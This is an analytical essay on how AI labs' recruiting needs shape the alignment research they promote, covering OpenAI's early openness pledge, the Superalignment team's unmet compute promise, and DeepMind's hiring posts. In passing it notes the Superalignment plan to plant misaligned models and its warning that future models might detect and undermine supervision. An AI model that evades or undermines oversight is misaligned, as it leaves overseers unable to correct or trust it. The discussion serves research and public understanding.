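# How frontier AI labs' hiring needs shape the alignment research they promote

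## What a lab gains by recommending a research agenda

The main frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each employs researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers or users intend. Each also tells the public which kinds of alignment research it thinks most important, through executives' essays, announcements of new teams and job advertisements. A student choosing a thesis topic, or a foundation choosing whom to fund, may read these texts as expert advice. The people who write them usually are experts, but they are also trying to hire. It is hard to tell from the wording how much the hiring shapes the advice, since a lab could write much the same thing whether it sincerely believed in a line of research or mainly wanted applicants.

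Alignment covers several problems. In an older hiring post, DeepMind described one team that worked to avoid cases in which "an AI system knowingly acts against the wishes of its designers". A separate team worked on making very capable systems do what people want, even when people struggle to know what that is.

Researchers organise such work into agendas, which are programmes of related research with a stated problem, a set of methods and some reason to expect progress. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check, such as writing a program too long for anyone to read. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, the kind of system behind modern AI, which developers train on data instead of programming line by line. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, including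 whether it has dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement of the company's position, lists scaling supervision and mechanistic interpretability among the directions the company was "most excited about".

Most of this research needs compute, the computing power for training and studying models, and labs ration it. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI's management reassessed each team's allocation every quarter, and that a team that wanted more chips between reviews had to ask for what staff called "flex" compute. An agenda can therefore lack compute even when it has a famous advocate.

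Advocacy here means public writing that presents an agenda as important or promising, rather than reporting a result. Other researchers can repeat an experiment, but they have much less to check when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in an essay on interpretability that recent breakthroughs have convinced him the field is "on the right track". That is a forecast by someone who knows the work well and whose company employs people to do it. The company's hiring incentive is whatever it gains in attracting, selecting or keeping staff by publishing such a forecast.

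### Attracting, sorting and keeping researchers

The incentive is large because skilled researchers are scarce. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that competition for staff in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most elite AI researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Those sums went to AI researchers in general, and alignment specialists may earn far less. But safety staff are expensive too. OpenAI offered $555,000 a year plus equity for a "head of preparedness", an executive who would work on reducing harms from its technology (Fortune, 2025). An essay that draws even a few good people to a lab is therefore worth what it cost to produce.

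The most obvious benefit of recommending a research agenda is that it attracts applicants. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), Amodei said that Anthropic had put one of its early teams on interpretability, and that the work had no commercial application for three or four years. Yet interpretability was "often a draw" for people who came to Anthropic, so the research helped the company hire well before it could hope to earn revenue from it.

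Labs can make joining more attractive by pointing to what only they can offer. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) tell prospective members of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team that they will have frontier models, inside information about how the company made them, and substantial compute. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI roughly as capable as a person across most kinds of task.) A reader who thinks an agenda is important and hard to pursue outside a frontier lab has little reason not to join one.

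Recommending an agenda also sorts applicants by outlook, and Farquhar and Shah are unusually frank about this. They describe how they think their team differs from its counterparts at Anthropic and OpenAI: it builds technical tools that governance will need, prefers producing knowledge to campaigning, concentrates on systems much more capable than today's, and tries to fit its projects into one overall approach. Their main reason for writing this down is "to select for candidates who are broadly ...". Someone who thinks the approach is wrong can decide not to apply, which saves both sides time. The drawback is that a team recruited this way will probably contain fewer people who doubt its premises, though Farquhar and Shah report significant disagreement among their colleagues about the best plan.

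Anthropic also screens for motive. Its interviewers ask candidates a blunt question about money because Amodei worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons, according to *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that candidates are asked what they would do if the company's stock fell to zero. This kind of question works better on people who have already absorbed the company's account of why its work matters, and most of them will have encountered that account in public essays.

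A lab's current employees also read what it publishes. Slashdot, in *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), quoted a Washington Post account of Amodei leading his workforce through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks to all staff. In that setting, an essay is partly a message to colleagues about their shared purpose. An anonymous OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to retain top researchers. Because the investor is unnamed and has a stake in the company, the remark is better evidence of what people close to the labs believe about retention than of what actually keeps researchers there.

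### Four routes from hiring to advocacy

"The lab promotes this agenda because it helps with hiring" can mean at least four things, with very different implications for the lab's honesty. To distinguish them, suppose that researchers across the field, when asked privately, give an agenda an average 30 per cent chance of producing a method that works.

The lab may choose between two equally promising agendas by picking the one that more good applicants want to work on. It can then publish the 30 per cent figure unaltered. The choice may even make scientific sense, since an agenda that ten strong researchers are eager to pursue will tend to move faster than one that interests two. Readers are misled only if they assume the lab picked the agenda because it rated its chances higher.

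Most critics have overstatement in mind. In this case the lab has already settled on the agenda and its own staff believe the 30 per cent figure, but the public essay reads as though the figure were 60. A lab can also exaggerate without using a number, by leaving out the main objection or calling a first result a breakthrough.

Selective publication leads readers to rate a method too highly, even when every sentence in every paper is accurate. If the lab's team runs ten studies and writes up only the four that turn out well, readers see four successes and no failures.

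The last route is self-selection, in which people who already believe in an agenda join the lab and sincerely promote it. Suppose individual estimates are spread evenly from 10 to 50 per cent, and only people above 40 apply. Those who join will average 45 per cent. The lab's staff will nearly agree with one another, and their average will be 15 points above the field's, although nobody has misstated a belief. The joiners may be right, since people who rate an agenda highly have sometimes examined it more closely than those who do not.

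Of the four routes, only overstatement requires anyone to claim more than they believe, so the other three aren't by themselves grounds for accusing a lab of dishonesty. But all four can leave readers too optimistic about whether the agenda will work, and a sincere enthusiast may be more persuasive than someone who overstates.

Self-selection is also the easiest of the four to find in public. Joe Carlsmith had worked since 2019 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team studying the stakes of very powerful AI. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains his move to a job helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. He had been concerned about AI risk for years before he took the job. He showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, but stressed that he spoke only for himself.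 Whole teams can arrive in the same way. One Anthropic job advertisement told applicants that the company's research continued many directions its team had worked on before the company existed, including "Circuit-Based Interpretability", a forerunner of its later interpretability work. Anthropic's founders can hardly have invented that interest to recruit for a company they had not yet started, although the company may since have found other reasons to keep talking about it.

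### When candidates have the leverage

Researchers can also influence the lab. A lab has most reason to listen to a researcher while it waits for an answer to a job offer. The candidate can then ask for changes, perhaps a larger alignment team or a published safety plan. A candidate who declines can tell the recruiter why. The recruiter then has to explain the loss to a manager, and a complaint that keeps coming up may eventually reach the people who set strategy.

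Amodei has tried to use this mechanism on his competitors. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, "and then you see soon that there's interpretability teams elsewhere as well". He was still asking two years later, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*: "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it." If his account is accurate, rivals took up interpretability at least partly because it appealed to recruits. Amodei said Anthropic's own reason was safety. He also conceded that imitation removes Anthropic's competitive advantage, so it has "to invent some new thing" that others are not doing. A lab in that position has a continuing reason to be known for a distinctive agenda, and to look for another when the first becomes common.

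The evidence for all this is thin. The interpretability story comes from the head of the company it makes look good. He named no rival that changed course and no candidate who persuaded one to. He also offered two other explanations, that some companies found the work inspiring and that some feared looking less responsible than their competitors.

Curi's reporting is broader and mostly covers people already in their jobs. Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. But an OpenAI spokesperson said that although the company debates a lot internally, what it sees in its own technology "ultimately drives" its policy positions. Sources close to the companies said executives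 were also adapting to a political backlash and to scrutiny of safety incidents. Employees' leverage also has limits. OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi took as a signal of how much dissent the company would tolerate.

These episodes make it plausible that scarce researchers can influence a lab's politics. None of them shows researchers deciding which alignment agenda a lab pursues, and Amodei's anecdote is nearly the only evidence that they do. But if candidates do have some of this power, the hiring incentive can also do good, by giving a lab a reason to support the research it promotes. If a lab uses an agenda to recruit people and then gives it too little compute, former staff can warn the next round of candidates.

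### What would count as evidence

Sincere and inflated advocacy can read alike, so telling them apart requires other evidence. Internal documents are the most direct source. On 2 January 2016, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email that sharing all the company's science was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes" (the text is reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, a site that publishes company correspondence). A public essay would be unlikely to contain that phrase. However, such documents rarely become public, and a single email shows only what its writer was thinking that day.

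Job advertisements are plentiful but provide weaker evidence. When Anthropic advertised for a research engineer in alignment, it put scalable oversight at the top of its list of current topics. This shows which agendas the company uses to recruit, but not whether it oversells them, because a job advertisement is supposed to describe the work. Admissions of shortcomings are more informative. Farquhar and Shah tell applicants that their team's focus on future systems has probably made it late to useful work on present ones. The wish to attract people does not easily explain that admission, although the people they most want may be those who like candour.

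When a lab calls an agenda vital, the claim is more credible if the lab also gives the agenda people and compute it could have used elsewhere, and less credible if it provides too little. In 2023, OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its compute but, by Kahn's account, never delivered it. Even generous funding doesn't establish a lab's motive, since a lab might fund an agenda well because it attracts staff, or to please regulators or customers.

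A lab's later revisions show how it treats its own claims once results come in. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced its alignment work to applicants with two examples, amplified oversight (its name for scalable oversight) and mechanistic interpretability. By July 2026 Farquhar and Shah expected the team to spend a growing share of its effort putting its research into practice, mainly through "deep alignment and control", where control means limiting the harm a misaligned system could do. This change doesn't discredit the earlier post, since researchers should change their plans when they learn something, but the timing needs checking. A lab that keeps recruiting for an agenda after its own researchers have privately lost faith in it is overstating the agenda's promise, whereas if it tells applicants about the disappointment at about the same time as its staff, its earlier optimism was probably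 sincere.

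## OpenAI's early promise of openness, 2015 to 2016

Sutskever sent his email about recruitment three weeks after OpenAI's public launch as a non-profit research company on 11 December 2015. The co-chairs were Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who then headed the start-up investor Y Combinator and is now OpenAI's chief executive. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world. Companies such as Google already let their AI researchers publish a good deal, but according to Fortune (2015), commercial interests ultimately guided their work, unlike OpenAI's.

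The founders presented this openness as a way to make AI beneficial. They wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills, spread as broadly and evenly as possible. In March 2016, a fact checker from Wired asked whether OpenAI thought wide access was humanity's best protection. Greg Brockman proposed to answer that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check.

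### An announcement written for recruits

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' emails from this period, which later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's own blog posts. The emails leave little doubt that the announcement was aimed mainly at researchers OpenAI wanted to hire. In November 2015 Brockman sent Musk an early draft and wrote that the messaging mostly needed to appeal to "the research community (or at least the subset we want to hire)". Musk wanted something for the general public too, with a longer version for recruits linked at the end. By 8 December he was blunter, writing that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

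The timing suited that purpose. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) noted that the launch coincided with NIPS, AI's biggest technical conference, held that week in Montreal. Altman told Musk that DeepMind was "literally cornering people" there to stop them from leaving for OpenAI.

OpenAI's founders may have believed in openness even if they also promoted it to attract recruits. In June 2015, before OpenAI had any staff, Altman told Musk in a private email that a distributed version of the future seemed the safest. He was seeking Musk's support at the time, so the email was partly a pitch, but it suggests that the idea came before the recruiting campaign.

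In private, however, Altman expected limits on openness from the start. In the same June email he anticipated "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted researchers' contracts to mention the rule. The public announcement gave a much fainter warning. MIT Technology Review quoted it as saying that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website the sentence now ends "as possible".

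### Hassabis objects and Sutskever replies

Musk, Altman and their colleagues spent the following weeks praising open-source AI in interviews. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who then led DeepMind, complained about the interviews in an email to Musk. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem" and might even increase the risk to the world. He referred Musk to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, for the argument. OpenAI blacked out the sender's name when it released the email in 2024, but the copy from the court record, which Internal Tech Emails reproduced, includes it.

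Hassabis also had a competitive reason to object, since promising openness helped OpenAI recruit scientists, whatever it did for safety. On launch day, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's whole team. But Hassabis's objection was serious, and Sutskever treated it that way.

Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered within the hour, restating the worry more precisely than Hassabis had. If there were a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly, and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, a lab that published everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. That person could skip the safety work, and the fast takeoff would leave everyone else little time to respond. Brockman's balance among many agents would fail because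 one of them would suddenly be far more capable than the rest.

Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should publish less as powerful AI got closer. He read the company's name as a promise to spread the benefits of AI once it existed, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still "definitely the right strategy" for recruitment in "the short and possibly medium term". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

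Sutskever gave safety as his reason for becoming less open later, and hiring as his only reason for being open in the meantime. This makes sense as a policy, because publishing attracts good people and adds little risk while dangerous AI is a long way off, and the risk grows as the danger gets nearer. Someone could hold that view in complete good faith. But the public heard that openness was good for the world, and heard nothing about how it helped with hiring.

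OpenAI was more forthcoming about the time limit on openness than about recruitment. In draft answers to Wired, which Musk approved, Brockman wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term but might not be later, for example if a technology was dangerous. He did not mention recruitment.

Sutskever's email is unusually good evidence because it shows OpenAI's research director privately giving hiring as a sufficient reason for a policy that the company defended in public on other grounds. Some commentators have taken his parenthetical remark as a full confession, and TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that openness had been "mostly a recruiting tactic". That is too strong, because Sutskever was writing a quick reply to colleagues who already knew the rest of the case for openness, so he had no need to repeat it.

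OpenAI's early promise of openness is weaker evidence about alignment research. Openness was a policy on publishing, not a research problem like the one assigned to the Superalignment team that OpenAI announced in 2023. The emails show that hiring affected what OpenAI's leaders told the world about safety, but not that anyone chose an alignment agenda, or exaggerated its prospects, in order to hire.

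### The shortened quotation

The email became public after Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, alleging among other things that it had abandoned its original mission of creating open-source technology. OpenAI (2024) responded in a post on 5 March, arguing that Musk had always understood that the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI, and quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's "Yup" as proof. The quotation ended with an ellipsis just before the clause about recruitment. The post listed Sutskever as an author.

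OpenAI left the clause out of the main text of its post, but the post had a footnote at that point, and the company released the full email that week. A copy of the emails that sdan (2024) saved to the code-sharing site GitHub the next day has the whole sentence, and TheWrap quoted it too. But people who relied on the main text missed the clause. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, ended the sentence at "share the science", without the ellipsis. The cut is weak evidence of concealment, since the missing clause had little bearing on whether Musk knew that openness would end. The clause was also embarrassing, and OpenAI had no reason to draw attention to it.

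Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle what the founders had promised, because the jury rejected his claims in May 2026 without ruling on their merits, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Savitt was describing what OpenAI had promised Musk, a donor, and recruits may have heard something else.

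The safety reason for becoming less open also needs some scepticism, because secrecy can help a company compete. In January 2018 an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google, publishing its research might be "helping them out 'for free'", since Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman. In 2022 OpenAI removed the "open source" wording from its corporate certificate, according to Altman's testimony, reported in KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial. By then OpenAI had both safety and commercial arguments for publishing less.

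### What scientists will give up in order to publish

Sutskever assumed in his remark that openness attracts researchers. One plausible reason it would is that published papers build a scientist's reputation with future employers and colleagues, while secret work mostly doesn't. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tested whether scientists accept lower pay from firms that let them pursue and publish their own research.

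Comparing average salaries would be misleading, because firms that allow publishing may also hire stronger scientists. Suppose a strong scientist is offered $90,000 by a firm that allows publishing and $100,000 by one that doesn't, while a weaker scientist is offered $60,000 with publishing and $70,000 without. If the strong scientist takes the job with publishing and the weaker one takes the job without it, the job with publishing will pay $20,000 more, even though each scientist was offered $10,000 less for a job that allowed it.

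Stern avoided this problem by studying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one. He compared the offers made to the same person, so differences in ability between people did not affect the results. Employers that gave their researchers more freedom to take part in open science tended to offer lower salaries. This pattern held when he excluded academic jobs, but it depended critically on comparing offers within each person.

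The lower offers suggest that scientists' taste for open research outweighed an opposing effect on pay. A firm whose scientists publish may get earlier access to useful discoveries made elsewhere, and it could share the gains with its staff through higher pay.

How far the finding applies to OpenAI is uncertain. Two offers to the same biologist can differ in job security or quality of colleagues as well as openness. Stern's measure also combines freedom to publish with freedom to choose one's research, and a recruit might care much more about choosing their research. Sauermann and Roach, who built on Stern's work, note that many companies let their scientists publish. The AI labs at Google and Facebook, which competed with OpenAI for recruits, also did. OpenAI could offer a firmer promise of openness than they could, but this was a smaller advantage than the one Stern studied.

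### The pay cuts at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders expected recruits to accept a similar bargain. In their draft announcement, they warned that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" and hoped that the company's goal and structure would matter more to the best people. In the published version, they replaced the warning about pay with "the work is difficult". The warning may no longer have seemed accurate, because on the morning of the launch Altman asked Musk to approve raises of $100,000 to $200,000 a year for everyone in response to DeepMind's counteroffers.

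In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk OpenAI's pay figures. OpenAI had first offered its founding team $175,000 each. The day after the launch it added $100,000 and asked each member to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers. The team also received a small stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. New recruits would get $175,000 plus a performance bonus of around $125,000, which they could take as stock.

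For some, this was a large cut. Facebook had verbally offered one founder, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. It was paying Andrew Tulloch, whom OpenAI hoped to hire, $800,000 a year, much of it in stock. He stood to lose about half a million dollars a year. John Schulman, another founder, gave up little if anything, because DeepMind had offered him $250,000 in total and he thought he could get $300,000. The sacrifice is harder to measure because a bonus could be taken in Y Combinator stock. Brockman estimated that such a bonus might be worth $750,000 by the time its owner could sell the stock, eight years later.

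These figures partly support Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman, which The New Yorker published in April 2026. According to thezvi's account of it in *OpenAI #16*, programmers took "significant pay cuts" to join, and Altman told early recruits that OpenAI would remain a pure non-profit. Recruits were also choosing a non-profit and a mission they admired, so it is hard to say how much of the lost pay, if any, they gave up for openness. When the team was expecting counteroffers, Altman told Musk that they felt DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side, which sounds more like loyalty to a cause than a wish to publish. OpenAI relied on pay as well as idealism, and Musk responded to Brockman's figures with "Let's go higher."

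### Staff who talked of quitting

People who have taken a pay cut for a cause may leave if they think their employer has betrayed it. OpenAI's leaders seem to have faced this problem in 2017. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* describes a fundraising idea from that year, known inside the company as the "countries plan". Page Hedley, a policy adviser, had presented ways to avoid an international race to build AI. Brockman reportedly proposed that OpenAI instead play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the goal as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would feel it had to pay because the others might.

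Farrow and Marantz report that executives discussed the plan with at least one potential donor, and that OpenAI dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought Altman always gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk that the plan would cause a war.

Brockman says he was not serious. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, OpenAI called the account "ridiculous" and said people had at most discussed ways to encourage cooperation between nations. Hedley can only infer what Altman was thinking, and Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor. But Farrow and Marantz spoke to several people involved and reviewed documents from the time, so the story is better supported than Amodei's anecdote about rivals copying Anthropic's interpretability work. If the story is right, OpenAI's staff were able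 to stop a plan that appalled them. Disputes over which alignment research deserves more compute would rarely cause such alarm, and researchers may have much less power to win them by threatening to leave.

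## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 and 2024 OpenAI's alignment researchers had a long dispute with management over compute, and lost it. It began with OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a post of 5 July in which the company announced a new team. Its task was to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, who in 2016 had privately defended openness as a help to recruitment, would lead the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. The two of them wrote the post, and by the end of its first paragraph they had stated the problem, set the deadline, promised a large amount of compute and asked for "excellent ML researchers and engineers to join us". (ML is machine learning.)

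### The automated alignment researcher

At the time, OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Leike and Sutskever argued that people won't be able to do that reliably for a system much smarter than they are, so the method will not scale to superintelligence.

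Leike and Sutskever proposed to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then to run it on vast amounts of compute. This automated alignment researcher would help align a somewhat more capable system, which could help with the next one, and so on up to superintelligence. The plan depends on the first automated researcher being trustworthy, since it could otherwise pass its flaws on to the systems it helped to build. They therefore planned to train it, validate it and stress-test the whole procedure.

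Training requires some signal of whether the model has done well, even on tasks that people struggle to judge. To provide this signal, the team turned to scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. People would still be unable to supervise some tasks, so the team also had to understand generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned on supervised tasks to unsupervised ones.

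The team planned to validate the trained model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for worrying patterns inside the network. It would also train some models to be misaligned and check whether its methods caught the worst cases, since methods that missed planted flaws couldn't be trusted to find accidental ones.

This was a serious research agenda, and the team was fairly candid about the risks. It admitted that it might fail, warned in a footnote that future models might learn to detect and undermine supervision, and said in another that a solution would have to convince other experts in machine learning and safety.

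The post was also a job advertisement. Leike and Sutskever called the alignment of superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and thought that experts who had never worked on alignment would be critical to solving it. They told these experts "this is your time to make the switch!" and invited them to apply as research engineers and research scientists. Later that month, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Leike said that the team was hiring a lot of people. He particularly wanted newcomers to alignment because he thought there was a lot they could contribute.

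Calling alignment a machine learning problem makes the pool of possible recruits much bigger. An engineer who is good at training neural networks has little reason to apply if the hard part is philosophy or government. But the description also had a scientific case, since the systems OpenAI wanted to align were neural networks and every method in the plan involved training or examining them. Leike and Sutskever wrote that the risks of superintelligence would also require new institutions, and that OpenAI was consulting experts on the social side of the problem.

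They also told applicants that the problem was "tractable", which is harder to defend. They argued that many ideas had shown promise in preliminary experiments, that measures of progress were improving, and that researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. These are good reasons to think that a newcomer could do useful work, but much weaker reasons to think that anyone could solve the problem by the middle of 2027.

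### A fifth of what?

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superalignment over four years. Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation, as quoted by thezvi, put the pledge's potential value at more than a billion dollars. Few other employers could have offered alignment researchers a comparable amount of compute.

The words "to date" limited the promise to a share of the compute OpenAI already had. The South China Morning Post left out those words, writing that OpenAI was dedicating 20 per cent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to mean a fifth of all the compute the company would have during that time.

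The difference is large if compute grows quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and that this doubled every year. If it permanently set aside a fifth of the 2023 capacity, those 20 units would make up 10 per cent of the total in July 2024 and 5 per cent in July 2025. By July 2026, when the total reached 800 units, OpenAI could have kept its word while devoting only 2.5 per cent of its capacity to a problem that it considered one of the most important in the world.

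The promise was vague even with the words "to date". A source told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way of calculating the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year adding up to 20, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The table uses the same invented units to show how much capacity the alignment effort would have had each year under these readings, and under the reading without "to date".

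| Reading of the pledge | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all capacity, as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
| 20 per cent of the 2023 capacity every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 per cent of the 2023 capacity every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 per cent for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The top row is worth fifteen times as much as either of the bottom two. Someone deciding in July 2023 whether to join the team could not have known which of these OpenAI meant, and OpenAI may not have known either.

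The pledge was also unclear about which teams would get the compute. OpenAI committed it to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and although it called the new team its "chief basic research bet", it expected many other teams to contribute. It could therefore have argued that compute used elsewhere in the company counted towards the total.

### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never had close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its regular quarterly compute budget was far smaller, and management routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, were involved in the decisions.

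Farrow and Marantz, as quoted by thezvi, report that four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it had between one and two per cent of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the company's oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". If so, even that percentage may overstate the team's resources. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes the claim about hardware, but in the passage thezvi quotes, it does not deny the figure of one to two per cent.

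If OpenAI's capacity had doubled to 200 units by mid-2024, one to two per cent of it would have been 2 to 4 units, less than even the 5 units a year in the table's third row. This fits only the last reading, in which nearly all the compute arrives in the fourth year, and OpenAI closed the team before the end of the first year.

Murati's reported response to Leike makes it hard to believe that OpenAI was saving the compute for 2026 or meeting the pledge through other teams. When Leike complained to her, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If either explanation had been true, she could have told him so.

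Most of these sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both Kahn and The New Yorker, so the two reports may not be fully independent. Former members of a team that lost its funding are also likely to have a grievance. But Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company by talking, and Leike complained about compute under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The exact percentage is uncertain, but the team very probably got much less compute than the announcement led people to expect.

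It is unclear when the team's problems with compute started. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever left the board and never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems got worse after this, and that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share of compute. Another source said the problems had been there from the beginning.

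If the five are right, OpenAI may have made the promise in good faith and let it lapse when the team's protector fell out of favour. If the refusals began in the summer of 2023, it is more likely that the people who controlled the compute never meant to hand it over. Both accounts can be true, since the problem could have existed from the start and then got worse. Murati's remark fits early trouble better, but she made it after the fact, and someone defending a broken promise has an obvious reason to say that nobody could have kept it.

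### Weak teachers and strong students

In December 2023, the team released *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which addressed the part of its plan concerned with tasks that people can't supervise. Since there was no superintelligence to study, the team studied a smaller version of the problem, in which a weak AI model, standing in for the human, supervised a stronger model, standing in for the superintelligence.

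Suppose, for example, that a weak model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and that a strong model would answer 90 per cent correctly if researchers trained it on the right answers. Instead, they train it on the weak model's answers, including the mistakes. If the strong model only learns to copy those answers, it will also score 60 per cent. If it scores 75 per cent, it has closed half the gap between 60 and 90, probably because the flawed answers were enough to bring out abilities it already had. This would be encouraging for alignment, because it would mean that people might get good behaviour from a system whose work they can only partly judge.

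Kahn describes the team's experiments as a success in getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, but "control" may be too strong a word. A model that does better on a test than the weaker model that taught it has learned well from imperfect lessons, but this doesn't show what it would do if it had reasons to deceive the weaker model.

Later theoretical work has clarified when the method can be expected to succeed. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the strong student model's errors in classification, where a model sorts items into categories. The main limits are the quality of the weak teacher and what the training rewards. The teacher has to generalise well and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Too much training also does harm, because the student starts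 to learn the teacher's mistakes. For tasks in which the model predicts a quantity, the paper shows that under certain assumptions the student beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree.

In the situation that worried Leike and Sutskever, people are the weak teachers. These bounds suggest that a superhuman system's training would suffer if human judgements of its work were poor or confidently wrong. Still, other researchers found the team's idea worth analysing more than a year later, which is some evidence that the agenda had scientific merit apart from its value in attracting staff. OpenAI also funded outside work on the same problem through a grants programme. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

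### The team closes

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs. According to Quartz, the company said its other research efforts would absorb the team's work. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months.

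Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said they wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". Kahn took this as a turn towards testing the models that OpenAI was then developing, and away from theoretical ideas about making later ones safe. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because the Superalignment team had also planned to experiment on existing models, and Quartz notes that Altman and Brockman promised safety research on different timescales. Their approach no longer included a team with a deadline and a claim on the company's compute.

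Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2024) described it as a new team with the same charge as the old one, but its job was to advise the company on safety and security decisions, not to work out how to align a superintelligence.

Safety researchers kept leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned, told Fortune (2024) that, by his own estimate, about half of OpenAI's AI safety staff had left within several months. The broken pledge can't account for all of these departures. Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, Altman later gave his own explanation, telling The New Yorker that his "vibes" were a poor fit for much "traditional A.I.-safety stuff".

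### A "pretty effective retention tool"

When Farrow and Marantz asked Leike about the episode, he told them, "It was a pretty effective retention tool," according to thezvi. The remark comes just after their description of the announcement and its promise of compute, so "it" could mean the pledge or the whole team. The two are hard to separate because the pledge made the team look serious. A researcher who worried that OpenAI was neglecting safety now had a reason to stay and see what the new team could do with a fifth of the company's compute.

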